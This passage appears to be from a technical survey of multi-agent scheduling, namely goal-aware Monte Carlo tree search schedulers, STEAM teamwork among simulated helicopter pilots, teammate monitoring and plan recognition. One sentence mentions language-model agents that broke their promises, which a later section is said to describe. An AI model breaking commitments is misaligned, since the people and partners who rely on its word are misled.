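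A goal-plan tree shows every way an agent's program can achieve one goal. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) calls it a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms. Dann and colleagues illustrate it with the goal of getting to the airport. The agent can drive if it has a car, or take a taxi if it has money. These plans are alternative branches below the goal, so the agent needs only one of them. Once it chooses a plan, it must complete every branch below that plan. To drive, for example, it must walk to the car, get in, drive to the airport and park. Driving to the airport is itself a subgoal with two plans. The agent goes straight there if the car has enough fuel, and by way of a petrol station if not.

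An observer with a copy of this tree knows much more than the agent's goal. Once the agent gets into the car, the observer can rule out the taxi and, if the tank is nearly empty, expect a stop for fuel.

Most agents have several goals at once, with a tree for each, and can switch between them after any step. The order matters because one plan may destroy something that another needs. The following is a concrete version of an abstract example in Logan's 2024 slides, *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*. One agent has to drill a hole, which requires the power to be on, and then lock the storeroom. Another has to fetch paint from the storeroom and then switch off the power. There are six ways to interleave these four steps. Four of them work, and the other two fail because one agent finishes both its steps before the other starts.

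An agent that considers only its own plans has no reason to avoid those two orders. If it drills the hole and immediately locks the storeroom, it achieves its goal but leaves the paint locked inside.

### Monte Carlo tree search

With a dozen goal-plan trees there are far too many possible orders to check, so the schedulers in these papers sample them. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also features in programs for playing Go. It builds a search tree in which the root is the present situation and each branch is a possible next step. The program repeats four phases:

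1. Selection: starting at the root, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new node for each step that is possible from there.
3. Simulation: it picks one of the new nodes and plays on from it at random until nobody can do anything more, then counts the goals achieved.
4. Back-propagation: it uses the result to update the average payoff of every node on the path back to the root.

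In the selection phase, the program has to balance steps that have done well so far against steps it has hardly tried. It chooses the step with the highest value of

average payoff + c √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of simulations so far, n is the number of times it has tried this step, and c is a constant, which Dann and colleagues set to √2. Suppose that after 100 simulations the program has tried one step 80 times, with an average payoff of 5.0, and another 20 times, with an average of 4.8. The second term adds 0.48 to the first step and 0.96 to the other, so the program tries the less familiar one next.

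When its budget runs out, the agent takes the step from the root that did best in the simulations. Dann and colleagues allowed 100 expansions with ten simulations each, or 1,000 simulations per real step.

Yao and Logan had already built a scheduler of this kind for a single agent, and it outperformed most earlier methods. It can detect a change made by another agent but can't predict it, because its simulations leave out other agents' actions.

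### Adding the other agent

Dann and colleagues kept this algorithm and let the other agent take turns in the search. The scheduler needs two further pieces of information to do this. One is a set of goal-plan trees for each agent, showing what it wants and how it might go about getting it. The other is a payoff matrix P, in which the entry Pᵢⱼ lists what agent i gains when agent j completes each of its goals. If Cⱼ is a list with a 1 for each goal that agent j has completed and a 0 for each that it has not, agent i's payoff at the end of a simulation is

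payoffᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · Cⱼ

The sum covers all the agents, including i itself. Suppose a scheduler completes five of its own goals and the other agent completes four. Dann and colleagues tested three settings, which would score this result differently:

- allied: every goal counts +1, so the payoff is 9
- neutral: only the scheduler's own goals count, so the payoff is 5
- adversarial: the other agent's goals count −1 each, so the payoff is 1.

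In the selection phase, the scheduler assumes that each agent chooses steps that favour its own payoff. In the simulation phase, all agents act at random. The scheduler can also pass, since advancing a goal sometimes blocks an ally or helps an opponent. It tracks the other agent's progress by watching for changes in the world. If an action matches the next step in one of that agent's trees, the scheduler marks the step as done, and otherwise it records nothing.

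In the storeroom example, an aware scheduler would find that simulations in which it locks the door early tend to end with fewer goals achieved, so it would work on something else until the other agent had the paint.

### What the information was worth

Each trial had two agents with six goals each. Dann and colleagues generated 100 random sets of goal-plan trees with a program designed to produce conflicting goals and actions. Every pair of schedulers played each set twice, swapping tasks and turn order the second time, because the agent that moves first tends to complete more goals.

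In the allied setting, two aware schedulers completed an average of 11.125 of the 12 goals, compared with 10.775 for two unaware ones. The difference is only 0.35 of a goal, but it reduces the number of uncompleted goals by more than a quarter. One aware scheduler with an unaware partner completed 11.188, so making the second agent aware brought no further benefit.

The partners also included simpler schedulers. "First in, first out" finishes one intention before starting the next if it can, "round robin" advances each intention in turn, and the random scheduler picks any intention it can advance. The table shows the effect of replacing an unaware scheduler with an aware one alongside each of these partners.

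| Partner | Team total, unaware → aware | Partner's own goals, unaware → aware |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware tree search | 10.775 → 11.188 | 5.387 → 5.699 |
| First in, first out | 9.967 → 10.148 | 4.698 → 4.739 |
| Round robin | 8.733 → 9.233 | 3.483 → 4.040 |
| Random | 9.172 → 10.034 | 3.756 → 4.636 |

The gain from knowing the other agent's goals is small when that agent is competent and about twice as large when it schedules at random. With the random partner, all of the gain came from goals the partner completed. The aware scheduler completed 5.398 of its own goals and the unaware one 5.417, but the random scheduler completed nearly one more goal when its partner was aware, even though its own program was unchanged. Counting only an agent's own goals would therefore miss the harm an unaware agent does to its partner.

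The partner's weakness doesn't fully explain how much it gained, since "first in, first out" is weaker than tree search and gained less. Dann and colleagues found that their aware scheduler also had trouble obstructing this partner in the adversarial setting. They suggest that finishing one intention before starting another protects plans from interruption. If so, such a partner would also have less to gain from a considerate ally.

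In the adversarial setting, the aware scheduler completed 5.418 goals and its unaware opponent completed 4.712, a difference of 0.706. Two unaware schedulers playing each other completed 5.360 each, so most of the aware scheduler's lead came from obstructing its opponent. No plan was designed to disrupt another, so the aware scheduler obstructed its opponent only by choosing when and how to pursue its own goals.

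A scheduler that saw only half of the other agent's trees still benefited. The neutral setting is a better guide to how much, because the printed table for the allied setting gives two different totals for the same pairing of this scheduler with an unaware one. When paired with an unaware agent in the neutral setting, the unaware scheduler completed 5.424 of its own six goals, the half-informed one 5.539 and the fully informed one 5.606. Half the information therefore gave a little over 60% of the benefit of full information.

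Whether the scheduler was right about the other agent's attitude mattered much less. Dann and colleagues had expected it to do better if it correctly assumed that unaware partners were selfish, but this assumption changed the team's score by only about 0.2 in either direction. Extra computation didn't help much either. A scheduler with five times as many expansions beat the standard aware one by 0.11 goals.

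A single scheduler controlling all 12 goals completed 11.28 of them, slightly more than any pair, but took 36% longer than the two fully aware schedulers. So in this test, an owner who controls both agents gains little from having them model each other.

### Known goals, unknown programs

If somebody else built the other agent, its goal-plan trees are probably unavailable. *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Black-Box Agents* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that knows the other's goals but not its program. The agent could assume that the other's program is the same as its own, but this can lead to conflicts. In the paper's example, an agent's plan for the household chores is to do the laundry, then vacuum, then wash the dishes. It expects another agent with the same chores to wash the dishes last, so it plans to prepare lunch at the sink. But the other agent's program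 starts with the dishes, so the two conflict over the sink.

Their solution was to keep only the parts of the order that the task requires. In its own goal-plan tree, the scheduler places one step before another if the first brings about something that the second needs. Any third step that would undo that result has to come before both or after both. Washing the dishes doesn't depend on the laundry, so the scheduler allows either order. The drawback is that each simulated agent has more options at every point, so the same number of simulations has to cover more possibilities.

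The researchers compared this flexible scheduler with the 2020 one, which now had to assume that the other agent's plans matched its own. They generated 500 random sets of tasks in which every subgoal had two plans. The table gives the number of goals, out of 12, that two allied agents of the same kind completed.

| Goals of the other agent that each one knows | Strict order | Flexible order |
|---|---|---|
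| None | 6.897 | 7.180 |
| Half | 9.343 | 10.446 |
| All | 10.157 | 11.475 |

In this experiment, two flexible schedulers completed 4.3 more goals when they knew each other's goals than when they did not, compared with a gain of 0.35 in the 2020 experiment. The most likely reason for the larger gain is that the new tasks contained more clashes. The researchers chose how many facts the plans shared so that there would be enough clashes to make the tasks non-trivial. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how they set up the experiment, and neither figure is a good estimate for a real warehouse or office.

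Even the strict schedulers, which were often wrong about the order of the other agent's work, completed 3.3 more goals when they knew its goals. The flexible schedulers completed another 1.3, partly because they had more freedom to arrange their own steps. As in 2020, making just one agent aware gave most of the benefit. A fully aware flexible scheduler and an unaware one completed 10.779 goals between them, which achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from making both aware.

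### A partner with a different kind of program

The 2021 method still relies on the other agent having a similar program. *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Reward Machines* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement and predicts the other agent's actions from a description of its task. A reward machine is a small automaton whose states are the stages of a task, for example "has the coffee but not the mail". The scheduler combines it with a list of the actions possible in each situation and works out how many steps remain after each action. It then assumes that the other agent will usually, but not always, take the shortest way to finish.

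They tested this in a simulated office where two agents each had to deliver coffee and mail. If the agents were ever in the same room, the trial ended and both failed. One agent took the shortest route and ignored the other. When the second agent also ignored the first, the agents succeeded in 40% of trials. The success rate rose to 62% when the second agent predicted the first agent's actions from its own plans, and to 91% when it predicted them from the description of the task.

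The middle result shows the danger of an agent assuming that others plan as it does. The second agent knew the other agent's goal, but used its own plans to model how the other would pursue it. Those plans included a rule against entering an occupied room. The second agent wrongly assumed that the other would also obey this rule, so no collision ever occurred in its simulations.

Assuming that other agents run the same program helps when they do. In a second environment, Craft World, where agents gather materials and make things from them, the researchers compared the two methods in 12 combinations of scenario and partner for each type of partner. With partners that had identical plans, the scheduler that modelled them on itself scored higher in 11 combinations and tied in the other. With partners of a completely different design, the scheduler that used the task description scored higher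 in all 12.

### Inferring the goals while acting

All these schedulers were given at least some of the other agent's current goals. In a disaster response, an agent may know that others could be searching for survivors or giving first aid, but not which they are doing now. Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, gave their scheduler only a list of possible goals and had it infer the current ones while it did its own work.

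Before the trials, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action for an agent pursuing one particular goal. During a trial, the scheduler uses these values to calculate how surprising each observed action would be if the agent were pursuing that goal, giving more weight to recent actions (a later section explains the probability calculation behind such methods). The scheduler then keeps every goal that fits nearly as well as the best one, because the other agent may have several. With five possible goals, this method needs five sets of values, while treating each combination of goals separately would have required 32.

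For example, one agent in Craft World might be making an axe, a bed, a bridge, cloth or rope. It collects a piece of iron. Only axes and bridges require iron, so the scheduler drops the other three goals. When the agent later walks past grass without picking it up, cloth and rope become even less likely, but a bed remains plausible because it also requires wood, which the agent may be collecting first.

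The scheduler still has to use the inferred goals to predict the other agent's actions. In its simulations, the other agent pursues the inferred goal that currently has the highest value until it achieves that goal or no longer can, then moves on to the next.

The researchers ran 500 random trials for each combination of ten scenarios and four kinds of partner. In one scenario, the scheduler could mine gems, which requires an axe, or gold, which requires a bridge. The partner's goal was to mine gems, and it would use some of the iron and wood to make its own axe, leaving too little for the scheduler to make both tools. When the partner used unaware tree search, an unaware scheduler mined 2.33 items on average, one that inferred the partner's goal mined 3.44, and one that knew the goal from the start mined 3.96.

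Over all 40 combinations, the scheduler that inferred goals scored 0.79 points more than the unaware one and 0.20 less than the one that knew the goals. It beat the unaware scheduler every time. Inference therefore provided about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing the goals. It took less than a millisecond per decision, while the simulations took about 4.5 seconds. The objection that goal inference requires too much computation therefore doesn't apply here, although the list of goals was short and the training was done beforehand.

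The scheduler that inferred the other agent's goals did better than the one that already knew them in nine of the 40 combinations, according to the paper's tables (eight according to its text). Dann and colleagues attribute this to how the two schedulers predicted the other agent's actions. The fully informed scheduler assumed that the other agent would find the most efficient way to achieve all its goals together, while the other scheduler assumed that it would pursue one goal at a time. Some partners behaved more like the agent that pursues one goal at a time. When the partner did plan for all its goals together, the fully informed scheduler had the highest score in all ten scenarios.

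The method can also work when the true goal is missing from its list. In one scenario the other agent's goal was to make a stick, but the scheduler's list included only cloth and planks. It still did better than the unaware scheduler, probably because planks and sticks both require wood. It could detect the competition for wood, even though it couldn't predict all of the other agent's movements. A goal less similar to those on the list would presumably have been harder to handle.

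### Turns, visibility and numbers

These experiments are simpler than most real situations. In the 2020 paper, for example, Dann and colleagues made the agents take turns so that two agents could never change the same thing at the same moment. Without turns, an aware scheduler would have more conflicts to prevent, but the other agent would also be harder to predict. The results don't show which effect would be larger.

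The agents also see everything that happens. In a building, walls would hide the other agent's progress from a scheduler. The type of goal recognition used in 2023 has worked with missing and noisy observations in other tests, but the researchers did not test their scheduler under those conditions.

The tasks are also artificial, and the 2020 and 2021 results show how much the loss from not knowing the other agent's goals depends on how often the agents clash. This is a strong reason not to use the numbers as estimates. It only slightly weakens the conclusion that knowing the other agent's goals helps, because the benefit appeared in random trees, an office and Craft World, and in both cooperative and competitive settings. A more important limitation is that closely overlapping teams ran all these comparisons and built each scheduler on the previous one.

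All the experiments had exactly two agents. With more, an observer may also need to know which agents are working together. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition…* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses this problem in a world where agents stack blocks. Its benchmark has 7,154,784 possible combinations of teams and goals at every step. The method scores each possible team and goal separately and skips any division into teams whose best possible total is too low to compete. It finds the same best explanation as checking every combination and runs 2.4 to 2.9 times faster. It requires that each team's score not depend on the other teams' goals. The observer only watches, so the study doesn't measure how much knowing the teams and goals would improve the observer's own decisions.

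*Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) returns to a single agent's own intentions and allows for more complex goals. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to plan actions that help reveal another agent's goal. In the paper's grid world, this works significantly better than passive observation.

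Agents can also tell each other what they want. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, studied a game in which two players take turns moving one token through a maze, and each sees different walls. A player can send its partner a list of squares it wants the partner to visit next, and the program's tree search gives a bonus for reaching them. In simulations, tree search succeeded more than 99% of the time with or without these messages, but the messages reduced the number of moves and handovers. With human partners, the success rate was 5.56% higher when the messages covered several steps than when they covered one.

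## Simulated helicopter teams that fell apart

The agents in the scheduling experiments got in each other's way because they did not know each other's goals. In the mid-1990s Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, found a different problem in teams whose members all had the same mission. He and his colleagues wrote programs to pilot attack helicopters in a battlefield simulator for military training. A company of up to eight helicopters would fly 25 to 50 kilometres to a holding point. One or two scouts then went ahead to check the position the company would attack from, and reported back. The others moved up, attacked, and flew home with the scouts.

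Each pilot was a separate program of about 1,000 rules, with its own plan for the mission. The programmers had added coordination as extra steps in these plans. For example, a scout's plan included a step to tell the others that it had checked the position, and each pilot in a formation had a partner to follow. In October 1995 the company took part in a three-day exercise with up to 400 simulated agents. Tambe reported in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (1996) that the company's tactics were adequate but its teamwork was not.

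### Three breakdowns

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists nine breakdowns. In one, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company stayed at the holding point indefinitely, waiting for its message. In another, the commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. It coordinated with the company only through its partner, which the enemy had shot down. In a third, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but did not tell its teammates, so the company planned an unnecessary detour.

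Tambe traced these failures to the same gap in the programs. Each program represented its own pilot's activities but no team goal. The pilots waiting for a message at the holding point did not represent scouting as a task the company needed done, or the scout as the member it depended on, so the crash gave them no reason to change their plans. The commander treated the attack as its own task and had no duty to the others once the attack was over. The pilot that destroyed the vehicle removed the reason for a detour but had no commitment to tell anyone.

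A programmer can fix any one of these failures with a special rule, and Tambe's group tried that first. But they had to see each failure before they could write the rule for it, new failures kept appearing as the missions grew more complicated, and the rules were useless outside helicopter combat.

The designers had given all the pilots the same mission, so the pilots did not need to guess their teammates' goals. But a pilot could not tell whether its teammates were still pursuing that mission, and pilots were not required to notify each other when they stopped.

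### The joint persistent goal

Tambe found a remedy in a theory of joint intentions that Philip Cohen, Hector Levesque and others had developed a few years earlier. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argue that drivers who decide to go somewhere together as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules.

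Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, show why individual intentions are not enough for a convoy. Suppose A is leading B home, each intends to do his part, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognises a street and knows the way from there, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the possibility can mislead B, who may see A make an unexpected turn, conclude that A has given up, and make other plans.

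The theory replaces this arrangement with a joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In the version that Tambe used, a team has a joint persistent goal to achieve p if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want p to become true.
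3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a "weak goal".

A member with a weak goal either still believes that p is unachieved and wants to achieve it, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and has committed itself to making the whole team mutually believe this.

The second possibility is the important one. Levesque and colleagues first considered requiring every member to keep p as an ordinary goal until the whole team agreed to drop it, but a member who has learned that p is impossible cannot rationally go on pursuing it. Under the weaker condition, the member stops pursuing p but still has to tell the others. In the convoy, B has to signal before he pulls over. In the helicopter company, the commander may stop fighting when the battle is over but can't leave until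 the others know it is over.

Members also may not quit just because they suspect that someone else has, since the joint project would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt. A member may therefore waste effort on a goal that a teammate already knows is hopeless. Levesque and colleagues argue that the commitment is still reasonable, because each member can count on the others to tell it if it is wasting its time.

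In this theory, a joint intention is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing so. Bratman described this kind of commitment for a single person, and the theory extends it to a team.

### Intending that a partner succeed

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, build teamwork from a larger set of individual intentions. In their main example, Kate will make the appetizer for a dinner, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. They have what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan if they agree on how to divide up the dinner, each intends that the dinner get made, and there is a plan for each part. Kate and Dan each have an individual plan for their own dish, and they have a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert. Any of these plans may be partial.

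Kate must also intend that Dan be able to make the lasagna, which is different from intending to make it herself. Unlike an ordinary intention, this kind may never lead to any action. But it still rules out conflicting choices, such as using a pan when Dan needs it, and it can lead Kate to help him. She doesn't need to know the details of his recipe as long as the two of them can detect such conflicts.

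The two theories often predict the same message for different reasons. Under joint intentions, a scout that has finished its work tells the company because its commitment obliges it to announce that the goal has been achieved. Under SharedPlans, the scout intends that the company carry out the attack, and must work out that the company can't do so without knowing that the scouting is finished. Tambe notes that this takes more reasoning, but it also covers messages that a joint persistent goal doesn't require, such as the enemy's exact position. SharedPlans also covers tasks that nobody has taken on yet. The members all intend that somebody do the task, which leads them to volunteer or ask someone else.

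### How STEAM works

Tambe combined ideas from both theories in a program called STEAM, short for "a Shell for Teamwork". Each pilot still has a hierarchy of plans, but some are now team plans, labelled with the team or subteam that carries them out. Attacking the enemy is a team plan, while hiding behind a ridge is an individual one.

To start a team plan, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the others don't answer in time. The members confirm one after another, and the plan begins when all have done so. Each pilot keeps a private record of the world and a "team state", its own copy of what the team mutually believes. A team plan can end only through a change to the team state, so a pilot that privately learns something that would end the plan has to consider broadcasting it. In Tambe's example, a pilot on the way home sees enemy tanks. It broadcasts that the company should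 abandon its flight plan and evade, and it adds the tanks' position and direction because the programmers specified that the evasion plan needs this information.

STEAM also represents how a team plan depends on its members' roles. Some plans need every role. For example, the company can't wait for the position to be scouted unless someone is scouting. In others, any one member is enough, so an attack can continue as long as one helicopter can still fight. One role can also depend on another, as when pilots in formation follow a leader. A pilot therefore only needs to know whether a teammate still intends to perform its role and is able to, and doesn't have to infer all the details of the teammate's plan.

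If a necessary role fails, the company starts a repair, which is itself a team plan. The pilots look for a member that can fill the role and whose current job the team can spare. That member announces that it is taking over and drops any conflicting tasks. In an example from the 1996 paper, the crashed scout is also the commander of a company of five. Another pilot that can scout takes over that role, and the next pilot in the chain of command becomes commander. In the case Tambe describes in 1997, no replacement was possible, but the company recognised that the mission had failed and flew home instead of waiting.

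### When a message is worth its cost

Announcing the start and end of every team plan takes a lot of messages, and in combat a radio message may also reveal the company's position. STEAM therefore compares the expected cost of silence with the cost of speaking. Let τ be the probability that the teammates don't already know a fact, M the cost of the confusion that would follow if they don't, and C the cost of a message. If B is the benefit of ending the team plan properly, the expected values are:

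- sending the message: B − C
- staying silent: B − τ × M

A pilot should therefore send the message if

τ × M > C

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the others haven't noticed some tanks, and that the resulting confusion would carry a penalty of 50. The expected penalty for silence is then 5, so the pilot should report the tanks if the penalty for sending a message is less than that. In practice STEAM uses only the values low, medium and high. When visibility is good, its pilots don't announce that they have reached a landmark, because the others have probably seen it and a mistake would do little harm. They do report tanks, even though the others have probably seen those too, because a mistake could do great harm.

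A pilot may also be unsure whether an event should end the team plan at all. If δ is the probability that it should, and N is the cost of interrupting the team for nothing, the condition becomes

δ × τ × M > C + (1 − δ) × N

When δ is low, the pilot can send a milder message that reports a possible threat to the plan without calling it off.

The probability τ is a small agent model, since it is an estimate of what a teammate knows. STEAM gets it mainly from the assumption that teammates in the same place can see the same things.

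### Results in three domains

Tambe tested STEAM on the attack helicopters, on transport helicopters with armed escorts, and on simulated soccer players for RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition.

| Domain | Largest team | STEAM rules used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 283 | Avoided almost all the earlier breakdowns in benchmark runs |
| Transport | 16 | 283 | Needed no new coordination rules |
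| Soccer | 11 | 110 | Easily beat the winner of a 1996 preliminary competition |

The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and the expert pilots who set their missions reviewed the teams favourably. The soccer team used fewer of the rules because its players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed at something, such as making a pass. Without that information, they couldn't apply the rules for monitoring and replacing teammates.

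To test the message rule, Tambe compared the normal "balanced" team with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that rarely did. The balanced team completed the attack mission under six sets of conditions, sending fewer messages when their cost rose and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six attack helicopters, its simulation could no longer run in real time on the single workstation Tambe allowed each team. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. It completed a transport mission with only one or two messages, but went wrong when the transports arrived late at the meeting point.

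These comparisons are good evidence that a team needs some messages but can do without most of them. They are weaker evidence for the value of STEAM as a whole, because Tambe already knew about the breakdowns when he designed it and doesn't report how often missions succeeded with and without it. The clearest evidence that the model is general is that he reused all 283 rules unchanged for the transport helicopters, though that domain was fairly similar to the first.

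### Detecting a failure from a teammate's behaviour

The assumption that teammates see the same things also caused trouble. In one run, two attackers were supposed to land at a landmark while the scout flew on, but one attacker's sensor failed to detect the landmark. Pilots using STEAM don't always announce a landmark that everyone should be able to see, so the attacker got no message and flew on with the scout. It had seen the other attacker land but drew no conclusion from this, and neither teammate told it that anything was wrong.

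Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, enabled a pilot to draw that conclusion. Their program, SAM, monitors the teammates, finds the plans in its library that would explain their actions, and compares these with the pilot's own plan. Individual plans may differ for good reasons, but all members should be following the same team plan, so a difference in team plans means that coordination has failed.

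SAM next looks for a cause. The attacker is still following the plan "fly the route", which ends if the pilots see the enemy, reach the landmark or are ordered to halt. Its teammate seems to have switched to "wait at the point", which begins when the pilots reach the landmark. Only reaching the landmark would both end the first plan and start the second, so SAM infers that the teammate believes they have reached it. The attacker adopts this belief and lands.

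Kaminka and Tambe tested every combination of pilots missing the landmark, first with an attacker running SAM and then with the scout running it. At least one pilot missed the landmark in 14 of the 16 runs. SAM detected 11 of these failures and correctly diagnosed nine, and the team recovered in all nine. Monitoring that relied only on each pilot's own sensors would have detected none. In two of the three undetected failures, all three pilots missed the landmark, so there was no disagreement to detect. In the third, only the scout saw the landmark. The attacker misread the scout's plan because a scout flies forward whether it is following the route or scouting ahead.

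### How much a monitor needs to know

*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2000) proves that this kind of ambiguity limits what any single monitor can do. When several explanations fit, an optimistic monitor picks the one in which the team agrees most, so it never raises a false alarm but misses some failures. A pessimistic monitor picks the one with the most disagreement, which catches every failure but also produces false alarms. In the landmark scenario, an attacker that monitored optimistically detected four of the six disagreements. One that monitored pessimistically detected all six but also raised false alarms in both cases where the team agreed.

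No fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can avoid both false alarms and missed failures. If a teammate behaves the same way under two plans, the monitor sees the same thing whether the teammate is following the right plan or the wrong one. A rule that gives the same answer for the same observations must be wrong in one of these cases.

The solution is to have the members watch each other. Kaminka and Tambe's helicopters had four team plans:

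| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Fly |
| Wait at the point | Land | Fly |
| Halt on orders | Land | Land |
| Join the scout | Fly | Land |

For any two of these plans, either the attackers or the scout behave visibly differently. Suppose both attackers miss the landmark and keep flying the route, while the scout sees it and switches to the second plan. The attackers notice nothing, because the scout flies in both plans. But the scout sees that the attackers are still flying when they should have landed. Kaminka and Tambe proved that if every pair of team plans has at least one "key agent", whose behaviour visibly differs between the two, and all members watch the key agents optimistically, then at least one member detects each disagreement and nobody raises a false alarm. The proof assumes that the members can always see the key agents, that the true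 plan is always among the explanations they consider, and that the whole team is supposed to follow each team plan.

A monitor can detect a failure even when it is wrong about a teammate's plan. In another scenario, the scout told the attackers to join it, but the message never reached them. The scout inferred that they had halted on orders, when they were still waiting at the point. Neither plan matched its own, so it knew that coordination had failed, although it got the cause wrong. The scout could detect the failure just by knowing that the others were not following its plan, but it needed to know which plan they were following to fix the problem.

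Good information about the surroundings can partly replace information about teammates. Kaminka and Tambe used records of two of their own soccer teams to measure how long groups of three players took to agree on a new plan. In the 1997 team, two such groups averaged 33 and 58 time steps without messages, and 6 and 7 with them, in games of 6,000 steps. The 1998 players were better at observing the field, and their groups took 13 steps without messages and about 4 with them. Without messages, the 1997 team did worse by about one goal per game and the 1998 team by 0.6. Only the 1997 team's drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are too similar to show that the 1998 team could safely do without messages.

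### What the designers had to supply

In all these methods, the designers wrote a goal into every agent. They also specified which plans were team plans, which roles each plan needed, when each plan ended, and how serious a mistake would be. STEAM's pilots could discover that the team's goal had become impossible, but they never had to find out whether they shared a goal. If they disagreed about what to do next, the leader's choice prevailed.

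Mutual belief is also hard to reach over an unreliable radio. If the commander announces that the battle is over, it can't be sure the message arrived until the others acknowledge it. They can't be sure their acknowledgement arrived until the commander acknowledges that, and so on, so no finite number of messages can establish mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the team can always reach mutual belief eventually. STEAM repeats unanswered requests and treats the replies as sufficient, which works when only a few messages go missing. Tambe leaves the general problem open.

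The theory also fails if the members don't trust each other. If one party to a treaty doubts that the other shares its goals, or even believes that the other suspects it of such doubts, they have no mutual belief and therefore no joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues say that their theory offers no way to recognise a sincere commitment or avoid deception. Promises don't guarantee commitment either, and a later section describes language-model agents that broke theirs.

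STEAM's pilots could rely on each other because they all ran the same teamwork rules. Grosz and Kraus object to theories that require an irreducible group mental state, partly because under such theories any agents that might work together seem to have to be designed together. Their own theory avoids such a state, but it still needs partners that form the right intentions and beliefs. An unfamiliar agent may not know it should announce the end of a joint task, so its silence is not evidence that the task is still going on.

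Inferring a stranger's plan from its behaviour is harder too, because the observer may not have that plan in its library. Even a correct inference may be hard to interpret. Kaminka and Tambe point out that when agents cooperate only as long as it suits them, a difference between their plans may mean only that one of them has left the team.

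## Inferring a goal from observed actions

In plan recognition, an observer sees some of an agent's actions and has to infer the goal behind them, and often the rest of the plan. Models of other agents often leave out their goals, and plan recognition is the main exception because its central task is to infer them. The scheduler that inferred its partner's goals in Craft World used a method of this kind.

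### Libraries of known plans

Early plan recognition programs compared the observed actions with a library of plans written in advance. An influential theory from 1986 used logic to deduce what all the matching plans have in common. If a cook takes out flour and eggs, and the library has plans for pancakes and for a cake, the observer can conclude that the cook is making batter without guessing what it is for. Kautz, who co-developed the theory, distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that the agent is trying to make its purpose clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where it can't. Most of the work in this section is keyhole recognition.

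Logic alone doesn't show which of the matching plans is more likely. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 2013; first published in 1994) adds probabilities and avoids the need to write a separate library. The method is for robots that work together but can't always communicate, perhaps because a radio message is risky. If the robots have the same design, each already has the plans its partner is following. A program converts those plans into a belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect the probability of others. The network has nodes for each goal, each action and what an observer would see, because an observer can see a robot enter some trees without knowing that it is hiding.

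In their example, two scouts take turns moving to the next stop and taking cover there, each keeping watch while the other moves. When scout A sees scout B arrive at the next stop, the network gives a probability of 0.69 that B is in the middle of its normal move and 0.49 that it is dealing with an enemy, which was already fairly likely before the observation. If B then takes cover, the probability that it has completed a normal move rises to 0.83. But if B had gone in another direction and entered some foliage, the network would make it almost certain that B was hiding and give a probability of 0.64 that it had seen an enemy, so A should go to help. A therefore interprets the same action, going into cover, differently depending on what B did before.

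The plans contain no probabilities, so somebody has to supply or estimate them. Huber and colleagues had not yet tried the method on physical robots, and it could not handle plans with repeated steps.

### Replacing the library with a planner

An observer with a plan library can't recognise a plan that isn't in it. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner, which can work out plans for any goal from a description of the available actions. In their method, a goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in the order they were observed, even if the observer missed other actions in between.

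They illustrate this with a stack of six blocks lettered S, T, A, R, E and Y from top to bottom. The agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it take T off A, take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. T isn't in "year" and is the bottom block in "yeast", so an efficient plan for either word would leave T on the table. That leaves "tray", which has T at the top, as the only possible goal.

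To apply the rule, the program gives each observed action a marker that becomes true only if the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. It then adds the markers to the goal as extra requirements and runs the planner again. If the new optimal plan is as good as the one found without the markers, the goal stays on the list. The method can also use existing plan libraries, since Ramírez and Geffner showed how to translate these into planning problems of this kind in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016; written in 2009).

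In 778 problems, an agent spelled one of about 20 words with blocks, and the task was to infer the word from part of the agent's plan. Seeing 10% of the plan (about one action) left ten possible words on average, and seeing half left two. The exact calculation took at least 20 minutes per problem. An approximation that did no search took a third of a second, and its lists of possible goals agreed 74% to 94% with the exact ones, depending on how much of the plan was visible.

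This rule works only if the agent is perfectly efficient, because a single wasted step can rule out every candidate goal, including the true one.

### From costs to probabilities

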